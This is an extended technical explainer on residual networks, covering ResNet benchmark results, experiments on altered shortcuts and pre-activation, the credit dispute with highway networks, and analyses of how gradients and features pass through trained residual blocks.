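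With bottleneck blocks, top-1 error fell to 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152. The 50-layer network also used a different type of block and a wider stream than the 34-layer network, so depth may not account for all of its gain. From 50 layers on, the networks differ only in the number of blocks, and going from 101 to 152 layers reduced error much less than going from 50 to 101. The 152-layer network still needed only 11.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19.

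A single 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.49% when the researchers averaged its predictions over several image sizes. The competition entry combined six networks of different depths and had an error of 3.57% on the test set, compared with 4.94% for the group's best earlier combination. In their conference slides, He and colleagues also listed first places in ImageNet detection and localisation and in two tracks of the COCO competition, which tests how well systems find and outline objects.

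All these networks used batch normalisation, so the shortcuts might have depended on it. Greff and colleagues tested this by removing the normalisation from a 50-layer ResNet. Its training error was lower than with normalisation, but its top-5 error on validation images rose from 7.17% to 9.40%. Normalisation therefore improved that network's accuracy on new images but was not needed to train it.

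### From 20 to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used deliberately simple, narrow networks with three stages of 16, 32 and 64 features and option A at the transitions between stages. A network with n residual blocks in each stage has 3n blocks and 6n + 2 layers in total.

| Layers | Blocks | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 15 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
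| 44 | 21 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 27 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 54 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 600 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The figure for 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. That network was slow to start learning at the standard learning rate of 0.1, so training used 0.01 for about the first 400 iterations. The 32-layer ResNet had a fifth as many parameters as the best 19-layer highway network and roughly matched its error of 7.54%.

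The 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty, and its training error fell below 0.1%. The 110-layer network had a similar training error but a lower test error. This differs from degradation, in which the training error itself gets worse. He and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters may be too many for 50,000 training images. That explanation fits the results, but they did not test it. They used neither dropout nor maxout, which had helped other networks on this dataset, and left stronger regularisation for later.

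The result also doesn't prove that residual networks of this depth are always easy to optimise. When two networks both fit the training set almost perfectly, their final training errors are little evidence of which would be harder to optimise on a more difficult task.

### What the layer responses measure

If the residual hypothesis is right, the branches of a trained ResNet should have small outputs. Kaiming He and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, using plain networks of 20 and 56 layers and ResNets of 20, 56 and 110 layers. For each network, they plotted the standard deviation of every 3 × 3 convolution's output, measured after batch normalisation but before the ReLU or the addition.

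The ResNet layers generally had smaller responses than the plain ones, and the responses shrank as the ResNets became deeper. The researchers took this as support for their view that residual functions are closer to zero than ordinary ones, and concluded that each layer of a deeper ResNet tends to change the signal less.

They took the measurement after batch normalisation, where a feature's standard deviation is essentially the size of its learned scale γ. The plot therefore largely reflects these learned scales, regardless of the size of the convolution's output.

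In a plain network, these scales are almost arbitrary. If one layer's γ and β are multiplied by ten, its output grows tenfold, the ReLU and the next convolution preserve that factor, and the next normalisation divides it out. The network computes the same function, but that layer's response is ten times as large. A weaker response in a ResNet than in a plain network is therefore hard to interpret. The same objection applies to the first convolution in each residual block, which accounts for about half the points on the ResNet curves.

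The output of the second convolution, after normalisation, is F(x) itself. Its size matters only relative to x. A response of 0.5 is a large change if the values of x are around 1, but a small one if they are around 10. The plot does not show the size of x, so it does not give the relative contribution, ‖F(x)‖/‖x‖.

Comparing ResNets of different depths is more informative, because they shared an architecture and nearly the same training procedure. Smaller responses would mean smaller changes per block if the streams were similar in size, but their sizes may well have differed, since one stream is a sum over 9 blocks and another a sum over 54.

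Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, divided the norm of each branch's output by the norm of its input and averaged this ratio over CIFAR-10 images. Their networks included a 110-layer ResNet that, unlike the 2015 original, placed normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. In two other designs, which had only one convolution outside the residual blocks, the first few blocks changed the stream a great deal, with outputs up to twice as long as their inputs. Later blocks made much smaller changes. The contrast between early and late blocks was less drastic in the 110-layer ResNet and in a wide ResNet, both of which had learned projections between stages.

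They suggested that a network needs some layers that change the representation substantially, and that projections on the main path can make these changes if they are present. Otherwise the early residual blocks have to make them. So most blocks make modest changes, as the residual hypothesis predicts, but the shortcut does not force them to, since a branch can add a vector longer than its input.

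Modest changes also accumulate, so little of the first block's input can remain even when every block preserves most of its own input. Suppose each branch adds a vector 20% as long as the stream, in a direction unrelated to it. Each addition then makes the stream about 2% longer. After 54 additions, the original input is about 35% as long as the stream, and after 240 it is less than 1% as long.

*Step by Step Network* (2025) reports this kind of dilution in DeiT, a Transformer for images. It tracks a "shortcut ratio", which falls as the input's share of the stream shrinks. The ratio averaged about 0.5 in a 122-layer model but quickly approached zero in a 482-layer one. The paper argues that this makes very deep residual models harder to optimise, including those that are not Transformers. The 1,202-layer network's low training error on CIFAR-10 shows that such difficulties need not prevent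 a network from fitting a small dataset, but it is weak evidence about larger tasks.

### The dispute over credit

ResNets and highway networks are close enough that their inventors still disagree about who deserves credit for the idea. In May 2015, Srivastava and colleagues published the general highway formula

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · C(x),

with T as the transform gate and C as the carry gate. Their full paper appeared that July and was presented at the NIPS conference in December. He and colleagues posted theirs on 10 December 2015, with the formula

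y = F(x) + x.

This is the highway formula with both gates set to 1.

In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) treats ResNet as a highway network with open gates. Schmidhuber, who co-invented both highway networks and LSTM, places ResNet in a longer history of residual connections that includes the recurrent networks of the 1990s. A lot of credit is at stake, because the paper on deep residual learning is, by his account, the most cited scientific article of the 21st century.

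"Open gates" has to refer to the general formula, because the tied gates that Srivastava and colleagues used in their experiments cannot reproduce a residual block exactly. Setting both gates to one half comes closest, but it gives (H(x) + x)/2, which halves the input at every layer.

Kaiming He and colleagues cited both highway papers as "concurrent" work and drew three distinctions. Highway gates have parameters and depend on the input, while identity shortcuts have no parameters. When a carry gate closes, the layer no longer learns a residual function, but an identity shortcut never closes. Highway networks also had not shown accuracy gains at extreme depths, such as more than 100 layers.

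The first distinction is correct. The second is correct about the shortcut, but the further claim that all information always passes through is too strong for the 2015 design, because the ReLU after the addition can erase values and the shortcuts between stages discard positions. The third was a fair description of the published results. Srivastava and colleagues had shown that very deep networks could be trained, and had started a 900-layer run on CIFAR-100 by May, but their best CIFAR-10 result came from 19 layers. The two projects may have overlapped, as "concurrent" implies, but the highway formula was public seven months earlier.

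*Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, accepts that ResNet is formally a highway network with all its gates open. It adds that training a highway network would almost never leave all the gates open, because each gate has its own learned parameters, and that ResNet's main motivation was different. Srivastava and colleagues were the first to publish a general formula that includes the residual block and to train very deep feed-forward networks with shortcuts. Kaiming He and colleagues fixed both gates at 1, put at least two layers in each branch, and showed that ImageNet accuracy kept improving up to 152 layers.

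## The 2016 tests of altered shortcuts

The 2015 experiments mostly compared identity shortcuts with no shortcuts, so they did not show whether the input has to pass each block unchanged or whether any fairly direct path would be enough. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., March 2016) addressed this question. It analyzed what an unaltered shortcut does to the signal and the gradient, and then tested a 110-layer ResNet with its shortcuts altered in several ways.

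### The unrolled sum and its gradient

Let xₘ be the vector that enters block m. If nothing follows the addition, then xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + Fₘ(xₘ). Applying the formula again gives xₘ₊₂ = xₘ + Fₘ(xₘ) + Fₘ₊₁(xₘ₊₁), and repeating it up to a deeper block n gives

xₙ = xₘ + Fₘ(xₘ) + Fₘ₊₁(xₘ₊₁) + … + Fₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₁).

The state at a deep layer is therefore the state at any earlier layer plus the outputs of all the branches in between. In a plain network, ignoring activation functions and normalisation, it is the input multiplied by each layer's weight matrix in turn.

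For a loss E, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂xₘ = ∂E/∂xₙ · (1 + ∂/∂xₘ [Fₘ(xₘ) + … + Fₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₁)]).

When x is a vector, the 1 stands for the identity matrix and is the same term as the I in the product of Jacobians. Through this term, the gradient at block n reaches block m without passing through any weights. The other term is the sum of all the products of branch Jacobians, of which there are 2⁵⁴ − 1 for 54 blocks.

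Both formulas require that the shortcut pass x unchanged and that no operation follow the addition. The 2015 design breaks the first condition at the transitions between stages and the second by applying a ReLU after the addition. He and colleagues expected the transitions to matter little because their CIFAR networks have only two and their ImageNet networks three.

### Multiplying the shortcut by a constant

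If every shortcut multiplies its input by a constant λ, then xₘ₊₁ = λxₘ + Fₘ(xₘ). Over k blocks, the direct path multiplies the original input by λᵏ, and it multiplies the gradient by the same factor in the backward pass. The 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks, so λ = 0.5 leaves about 6 parts in 10¹⁷ of the signal, λ = 0.9 leaves about 0.3%, and λ = 1.1 enlarges it 172 times.

With λ = 0.5, each shortcut also halves the outputs of all earlier branches. The last branch contributes its full output, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter, so the final state depends directly on little more than the last few blocks.

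He and colleagues tested λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, taking the median of five runs for each design. The unaltered network had a test error of 6.61%. Halving only the shortcut made training fail, defined as a test error above 20%. Halving both the shortcut and the branch gave a test error of 12.35%. The training error was also higher than with the identity shortcut, so the problem was optimisation.

The direct path shrinks by the same factor, λᵏ, in both halved versions, so this factor cannot explain why only one of them converged. The range of functions they can represent cannot explain it either, because each branch ends in batch normalisation, whose learned scale could double and undo the halving of the branch. The formula correctly predicts that both versions will be hard to train, but it does not predict how hard.

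### Gates, convolutions and dropout

The other alterations replaced the constant with something learned or random. The gate g(x) applies a sigmoid to the output of a 1 × 1 convolution. In the highway-style version, g(x) multiplies the branch and 1 − g(x) multiplies the shortcut. The shortcut-only version also multiplies the shortcut by 1 − g(x) but leaves the branch unscaled.

| Shortcut multiplied by | Branch multiplied by | Test error |
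|---|---|---|
| 1 (identity) | 1 | 6.61% |
| 0 (plain network) | 1 | Failed |
| 0.5 | 1 | Failed |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.35% |
| 1 − g(x), bias 0 to −5 | g(x) | Failed |
| 1 − g(x), bias −6 | g(x) | 8.70% |
| 1 − g(x), bias −7 | g(x) | 9.81% |
| 1 − g(x), bias 0 | 1 | 12.86% |
| 1 − g(x), bias −6 | 1 | 6.91% |
| 1 × 1 convolution | 1 | 12.22% |
| Dropout of one half | 1 | Failed |

None of the altered shortcuts beat the identity. The closest was the gated shortcut with a bias of −6, which starts out nearly the same as the identity. Each of these shortcuts initially passes on 99.75% of its input, and 54 in a row pass on about 88%. Dropout sets a random half of the shortcut's values to zero at each training step, so its average effect is similar to scaling by 0.5.

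However, the gated results do not closely follow the starting product. Highway-style gates with a bias of −5 would initially let about 70% of the input through 54 blocks, but training failed. Shortcut-only gates with a bias of 0 reached 12.86% error, even though they start with the same 6 parts in 10¹⁷ as constant halving. Unlike a fixed constant, gates change during training, and when highway-style gates open the shortcut, they also shrink the branch. He and colleagues introduced the shortcut-only version to separate these two effects. It keeps the branch at full size, so the drop in error from 12.86% to 6.91% came from starting the shortcut closer to the identity.

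Greff and colleagues' objection also applies here, because a gate computed from one image position may be a poor match for a branch computed from a neighbourhood. The table is therefore stronger evidence against these gates than against gating in general.

In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) put dropout between the two convolutions of the residual branch and found consistent gains. Dropout in this position perturbs the branch's output but leaves the signal on the shortcut unchanged.

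### Why more flexible shortcuts did worse

Networks with a 1 × 1 convolution or a shortcut-only gate on the shortcut had higher training error than the identity version, although in principle they can do anything it can. The convolution can copy its input exactly, and the gate can come as close to copying as its bias allows, so the extra parameters should only help the networks fit the training images. He and colleagues concluded that good weights existed but gradient descent had failed to find them.

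A convolution on the shortcut brings back the degradation problem. The convolution starts from random weights and would have to learn to copy its input in every block. Batch normalisation after it can correct the overall scale of its output, but a product of many random matrices still stretches some directions far more than others.

In the 34-layer ImageNet network of 2015, however, projections in every block had lowered the error slightly, which He and colleagues attributed to the extra parameters. That network has only 16 blocks, so the losses from imperfect shortcuts compound less. If each shortcut passed on 90% of the signal, 19% would remain after 16 blocks, compared with 0.3% after 54. At some depth the harm to optimisation outweighs the benefit of the added parameters.

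The depth at which that happens is uncertain, since the 34- and 110-layer tests used different datasets and widths. On ImageNet, the altered shortcuts also gave clearly higher training error in a 101-layer network, which has 33 blocks. He and colleagues stopped those runs early to save computation, so there are no final accuracies for them. The result concerns unconstrained matrices, while later designs with several residual streams constrain the matrices that mix them.

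### Moving the ReLU and the normalisation

In those tests a ReLU still followed every addition, so even the unaltered network did not have a pure identity path. The ReLU's output feeds both the next shortcut and the next branch. He and colleagues moved it so that it acts only on the branch's input:

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + Fₘ(f(xₘ)).

Here f can be a ReLU alone or batch normalisation followed by a ReLU. They called this pre-activation because the activation now comes before the weights. The path through a stage then contains only additions, so the unrolled sum is exact within that stage. They compared five arrangements of the same components on CIFAR-10.

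| Arrangement | 110 layers | 164 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ReLU after the addition | 6.61% | 5.93% |
| Normalisation and ReLU after the addition | 8.17% | 6.50% |
| ReLU at the end of the branch | 7.84% | 6.14% |
| ReLU before the weights | 6.71% | 5.91% |
| Normalisation and ReLU before the weights | 6.37% | 5.46% |

Normalising after the addition rescales the shortcut's signal in every block, and the training loss fell more slowly at the start. The same issue arises with layer normalisation in transformers. Ending the branch with a ReLU leaves the shortcut unchanged but prevents the branch from outputting negative numbers. The stream's values can then only grow, even if an earlier block set one too high.

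Moving only the ReLU made almost no difference at these depths, but moving the normalisation as well improved the results. In the original block, the branch's output is normalised but then added to an unnormalised stream, so the next convolution receives an unnormalised sum. With pre-activation, every convolution inside a branch receives normalised input. The 164-layer pre-activation network had a slightly higher final training loss but a lower test error than the original, so He and colleagues attributed its improvement to regularisation, which reduces overfitting.

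A much deeper network, with 1,001 layers in 333 bottleneck blocks, gave better evidence for the clean path. Pre-activation lowered its test error from 7.61% to 4.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.82% to 22.71% on CIFAR-100. Training error fell very slowly at first with the original blocks but quickly with pre-activation. He and colleagues said the pre-activation blocks do not need the lower starting learning rate used for the 110-layer network of 2015.

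The ReLU after the addition changes the stream only where the sum is negative. In the 164-layer network this became rarer after some training, as the weights adjusted to keep the sums positive, but it happened more often at around 1,000 layers. The 1,001-layer comparison moved the normalisation and the ReLU together, so it does not show how much of the 2.69-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from each, but the clean-path argument does predict the difference in early training.

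Pre-activation helped less in shallower ImageNet networks. It lowered top-1 error from 21.3% to 21.1% at 152 layers and from 21.8% to 20.7% at 200. The original 200-layer network had a lower training error than the original 152-layer one, so its higher top-1 error came from overfitting, not a blocked signal. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that pre-activation made no significant difference on ImageNet below 100 layers.

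They also questioned whether such depth was worthwhile. Their 40-layer network, four times as wide as the standard design, had 8.9 million parameters, compared with 10.2 million for the 1,001-layer network. It was more accurate on both CIFAR datasets and trained eight times as fast. They partly blamed the identity shortcut for the inefficiency of thin, deep networks. Nothing forces the gradient to go through a block's weights, so many blocks may learn very little.

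### How many layers a shortcut should span

Shortcuts around two layers work better than shortcuts around every single layer, even though the latter would give the gradient the most direct path. In the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, He and colleagues measured a test error of 6.61% with two-layer spans and 9.90% with one-layer spans. Pre-activation lowered these errors to 6.37% and 8.91%. Even one-layer shortcuts remove most of the degradation, since the plain 110-layer network never got below 60% error.

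In the original design, a one-layer branch only shifts the weights of a linear layer, which explains why it adds little. Pre-activation puts a ReLU inside the branch, so the block no longer reduces to a linear layer. It still did worse, so something else must contribute.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis varied the number of convolutions each shortcut skipped in networks with 40 layers and 2.2 million parameters. Test error was 6.69% with one convolution, 5.43% with two, 5.65% with three and 5.93% with four. They suspected that longer shortcuts made optimisation harder because the network had fewer of them.

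The ranking of two-layer and three-layer blocks is not stable, however. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* (2016) added further shortcuts around whole groups of blocks. In one of its 164-layer designs, three-layer blocks had lower error after 164 passes through the training data (5.77% against 6.34%), but two-layer blocks had lower error after 500 (4.86% against 5.12%). If the only effect of longer spans were to slow optimisation, three-layer blocks should have compared worse in the shorter run.

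Li, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying ResNet*, offered a mathematical reason for preferring shortcuts that span two layers. They examined the curvature of the loss when all branch weights are zero. If the curvature differs greatly between directions, a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction is too slow for the flattest. This imbalance grows without limit as depth increases if each shortcut spans one layer, but does not depend on depth if each spans two. With spans of three or more layers, the curvature is zero in every direction, because the loss changes only if at least three weights in the same branch move away from zero together. Gradient descent then has difficulty leaving the starting point.

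In their CIFAR-10 experiments, only two-layer spans continued to benefit from depth beyond 400 layers. But ordinary networks do not start with all their weights at zero, and He and colleagues' 1,001-layer network trained well with three convolutions in each branch. The theory may explain an advantage for two-layer spans when the starting weights are very small, but it does not rule out longer spans.

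A shortcut's position can matter as well as its length. In *ANCRe*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed a network of three weight matrices with no activation functions and a single shortcut. The network computes W₃W₂(W₁ + I)x if the shortcut bypasses the first layer, and W₃(W₂W₁ + I)x if it bypasses the first two. They assumed infinitely small gradient steps and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and tracked the squared error L(t) over training time t.

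When the shortcut bypasses two layers and the weights start near zero, W₂W₁ + I is close to I. The gradient for W₃ is then nearly the full error, whatever the other two layers are doing. The loss therefore falls at least exponentially:

L(t) ≤ L(0) · e^(−2(1 − λ)²t),

where λ is now a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the starting weights. When the shortcut bypasses only the first layer, every gradient contains W₂ or W₃ as a factor, so small weights slow all three layers. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss can then fall no faster than 1/t² in some cases. Under exponential decay, each hundredfold reduction takes the same amount of time. At a rate of 1/t², it takes nine times as long as all the training so far.

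The exponential bound holds from any sufficiently small start, while the slow case is a constructed example. Its weight matrices start out diagonal, and the correct output is zero in one direction. As the product of the weights for that direction shrinks towards zero, its gradients shrink too. Simulations without the diagonal structure showed the same slow rate.

The analysis of linear networks does not explain the advantage of two-layer blocks in ResNets. In a linear network of K layers, the arrangement that trains fast is a single shortcut around the first K − 1 layers, whereas the ResNets with one-layer spans had a shortcut around each layer. In the three-layer simulation, a network with a shortcut around each layer trained faster than one with no shortcuts but slower than one with either single shortcut.

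Zhang and colleagues let the network learn the layout, since the best one probably varies between architectures. Each layer receives a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights that sum to 1. In a language model of about a billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 16.64 to 15.41. Always combining the first layer with the preceding one did worse than the standard design at 350 million parameters, with a perplexity of 19.94 against 19.00.

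With these weighted shortcuts, an early layer can reach a late one through a single learned weight instead of a long product of weights, so they need not contradict the 2016 finding that scaling the shortcut does harm.

### When the gradient can still vanish

He and colleagues argued that the gradient is unlikely to cancel, because the second term in the bracket cannot in general be −1 for every example in a batch. They inferred that a layer's gradient does not vanish even when the weights are arbitrarily small. This heuristic argument is weaker than the additive 1 makes it look.

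The gradient nearly vanishes whenever the second term is close to −1, which can happen without an unusual coincidence. In the single-number case, if every branch has a slope of −0.2, each block multiplies the gradient by 0.8, and 54 blocks reduce it to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ of its original size. The additive 1 is still in the formula, but the remaining terms add up to −0.999994.

For very small branch slopes, the claim is right about the gradient that reaches a block's output, but not always about the gradient of the weights inside the block. In a branch W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), the gradient for W₁ contains W₂ as a factor, and the gradient for W₂ contains the output of W₁. If both matrices are zero, neither receives any gradient. Li and colleagues' theorem covers this case for every span of two or more layers. Batch normalisation reduces the problem in practice by rescaling a convolution's output when its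 weights are small.

A rigorous version needs a limit on the branch. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a branch has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, its block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. The same limits apply to the size of the gradient as it passes back through the block. This extends the earlier bound for single-number slopes to whole vectors, but ordinary training does not constrain L.

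*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists the identity-mapping account as one of several current explanations of residual connections. Others treat the network as a collection of paths of different lengths or as an approximation to a differential equation.

### Adding the input does not preserve it

The unrolled sum always contains xₘ as a term, but if a later branch outputs −xₘ, the two cancel and later layers receive nothing of xₘ. Whether xₘ is preserved therefore depends on what the branches learn, even though the shortcut guarantees that it is added.

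The size of a branch's addition relative to the stream does not determine whether the stream's information survives. Suppose the stream is (10, 0.1) and a branch adds (0, −0.1). The addition is only 1% as long as the stream, but it erases the second entry. A branch that adds (100, 0) to every input contributes a vector ten times as long as the stream, but anyone who knows the branch can recover the input by subtracting that vector. When additions are small, most of the stream's length and direction probably survive, but any particular feature can still be lost.

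Behrmann and colleagues showed that a block y = x + F(x) is always invertible if F has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. To recover x, one starts with y as a guess and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − F(guess). Each repetition multiplies the error by at most L. A network that violates the Lipschitz condition may still be invertible.

They trained ResNets with and without this limit, after replacing the lossy transitions between stages with invertible ones. The unconstrained network was invertible after training on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Capping the stretch of each convolution at 0.9 made the CIFAR-10 network invertible and raised its test error only from 6.69% to 6.78%. A cap of 0.5 raised the error to 8.71%. Identity shortcuts alone therefore do not guarantee that a network preserves its input, but adding the limit can make it do so with little loss of accuracy.

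In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) studied individual features, or channels, in a trained 18-layer network. For each channel, he generated one image that strongly activated the block's input and another that strongly activated its branch, then divided the block's output for the first image by its output for the second. A high ratio means that the input feature mostly passes through, a ratio near 1 means that the block mixes the input with the branch's output, and a low ratio means that the branch mostly overwrites the input.

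All three patterns occurred. Overwriting dominated in the blocks that changed resolution, which have projection shortcuts. The other blocks were more mixed, except the last, where every channel had a ratio below 0.25 despite the identity shortcut. Channels that skipped had smaller branch weights, as the residual hypothesis would suggest.

A low ratio can mean either that the branch erased the input or that it added a much larger value to it. Longon tested for erasure by checking whether the branch's output fell as the input's activation rose. He found the expected difference between overwriting and skipping channels in one block but not in two others, and did not determine the mechanism.

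The evidence of cancellation is more direct in language models. Each Transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identified heads in a four-layer Transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes feed-forward neurons that write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, which would reduce the value they respond to.

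Such removal can be useful because the stream has a limited number of dimensions. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, where values left over from one pass can interfere with the next. Its constructions write values to the stream, read them, and reset them to zero using only addition.

Later additions can make an early feature hard to pick out, even without deliberate removal. A block at layer 30 receives only the total, so it cannot access layer 3's output separately. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that this output is usable only if it survives every update in between.

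## Removing and reordering layers in trained residual networks

The lesion test that Srivastava and colleagues ran on highway networks also works on a trained ResNet. When a block is removed, the next block receives x instead of x + F(x). If the network still performs well, x was a usable substitute for the block's output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie removed blocks this way in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) and concluded that a ResNet works like a large collection of shallow networks. Others took similar results as evidence that successive blocks refine a single estimate.

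### Eight paths through three blocks

Let x₀ be the input to three residual blocks. Substituting each block's formula into the next gives

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀))).

In a network with three residual blocks, the signal can go through the branch or along the shortcut at each block, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path skips every branch, three go through one branch, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Each additional block doubles the number of paths.

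In a network of n blocks, the number of paths through exactly k branches is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n, written C(n, k). Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with a mean of n/2, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. In the 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27 branches, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

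However, the formula for x₃ has four terms, not eight. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, objected that F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) splits into F₂(x₀) + F₂(F₁(x₀)) only if F₂ is linear. Another reviewer noted that the gradient does have the claimed form, because (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) expands into eight terms.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out the corresponding expansion for the forward signal. They multiplied every branch by a constant λ and obtained

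xₙ = x₀ + λ Σ Fᵢ(x₀) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(x₀)Fᵢ(x₀) + …,

where the first sum runs over single blocks and the second over pairs with i before j. Each pair contributes the derivative of the later branch applied to the earlier branch's output, instead of one branch applied to the other. Stopping after the first few terms gives a good approximation only if the branch outputs are small.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

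Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then deleted one residual branch at a time and measured the test error without retraining. For comparison, they used a 15-layer VGG-style plain network with 128 features in every layer, so that they could remove any layer.

Removing any single layer reduced the plain network to chance, but removing a block from the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the error rose modestly. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet behaved similarly, with larger effects at the resolution changes.

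Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting paths. Deleting a layer breaks a plain network's only path, but deleting a block leaves half of a ResNet's paths intact. If d of the n blocks are missing, the share of paths of length k that survive is C(n − d, k)/C(n, k). For 54 blocks, this gives:

| Branches on the path | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
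| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | Under 0.000001% |

The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random. It was around 20% with 10 blocks missing, which they called a slight drop in performance, although the intact network's error was only about 6%. Performance fell severely with 20 missing.

The number of surviving paths can't be the whole explanation. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, skipped 37 of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer ResNet and found that accuracy differed by 49.61 percentage points between the best and worst choices of blocks. Every such choice leaves the same number of paths, 2¹⁷. Path counting also doesn't explain why the resolution-changing blocks matter more, since each lies on half the paths, like any other block.

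In another experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks with matching dimensions. Swapping puts later transformations before earlier ones and creates paths that did not exist during training. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along paths of different lengths in the trained network. For each length k, they chose k blocks at random 1,000 times. Each time, they sent the gradient through the branches of those blocks and the shortcuts of all the others, then measured its size at the input. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k, as it does in a plain network.

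The average gradient through paths of a given length, multiplied by the number of such paths, gives an estimate of that length's contribution to the total gradient. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of the paths. A simple model reproduces this range. If each of the 54 branches cuts the gradient passing through it to a quarter, paths through k branches contribute in proportion to C(54, k) · 0.25ᵏ. This contribution peaks near k = 11, and lengths from 5 to 17 account for more than 95% of the total.

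The multiplication assumes that the gradients from all paths of the same length point in the same direction. If their directions were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the peak in the simple model would move from 11 branches to about 3. The conclusion that short paths dominate is therefore more reliable than the exact range of path lengths.

These measurements come from a trained network, and the balance may be different earlier in training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble's behaviour changes during training, mainly through the scale that batch normalisation learns. Veit and colleagues tested the role of short paths in training more directly. They trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which made the average path 11.5 branches long. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, but the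 difference was not statistically significant.

Veit and colleagues concluded that ResNets avoid vanishing gradients by providing short paths, not by preserving the gradient through their full depth. This is compatible with the additive 1 in He and colleagues' gradient formula, which corresponds to the path that skips every residual branch.

Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, turned average path length into a measure they call effective depth. For ResNets, they approximated it by averaging the lengths of the shortest and longest paths, which gives 26 for a 50-layer network. Weighting paths by their gradients lowered the measure by 12–17% in the four networks with more than one path. The reduction in the 110-layer network was much larger, from 27 branches to about 11, but Fischer and Pitts's ResNets had at most 16 blocks.

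Effective depth did not predict accuracy better than the number of layers did. Across eight networks, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.94, and Fischer and Pitts acknowledge that the sample is too small to separate the two measures. Their networks also reached only 69–76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the 20-layer ResNet of 2015 exceeded 91%, so the results may not carry over to well-trained networks.

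### Blocks as successive refinements

Greff and colleagues proposed that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, an idea they called unrolled iterative estimation. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones improve it, so deleting a block leaves its successors with a slightly worse estimate of the same features. This would explain how a block can work with an input it never received in training, which path counting does not explain. The representation changes between stages, which would also explain why the blocks that change resolution are harder to remove.

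Let aₖ be the value of a feature after block k, and A the value it is converging to. Greff and colleagues required the average of aₖ − A over the data to be zero after every block. Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next shows that the average output of each branch must also be zero. This fits an observation by one of the NIPS reviewers. If a branch added the same large vector to every input, later blocks would come to depend on it, and deleting the branch would hurt performance. Deletion has only a mild effect, which suggests that branches add little that is the same for every input.

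Across 5,000 ImageNet validation images, the average error in a 50-layer ResNet was close to zero in the first three stages. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low. The spread of the errors narrowed from block to block within each stage. This narrowing is weaker evidence if the target is the stage's own final output, because later blocks have fewer additions left before that output.

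They also reproduced visualisations of a single filter in the first stage. After the first block, three of the nine image patches that activated it most showed light sources and six showed reflected highlights. After later blocks, eight of the top nine showed highlights, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to the same kind of feature.

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a more precise meaning. If F(x) is small, the loss after the block is approximately

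E(x + F(x)) ≈ E(x) + F(x) · ∂E/∂x.

Training therefore favours branch outputs that point against the gradient, and each block acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent on the features. In the CIFAR-10 networks tested, the cosine between a branch's output and the gradient was negative for every block, and more negative for later blocks. For the last block of the 110-layer network it was about −0.1. This alignment is weak but well above chance, because the stream there has 4,096 values and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value.

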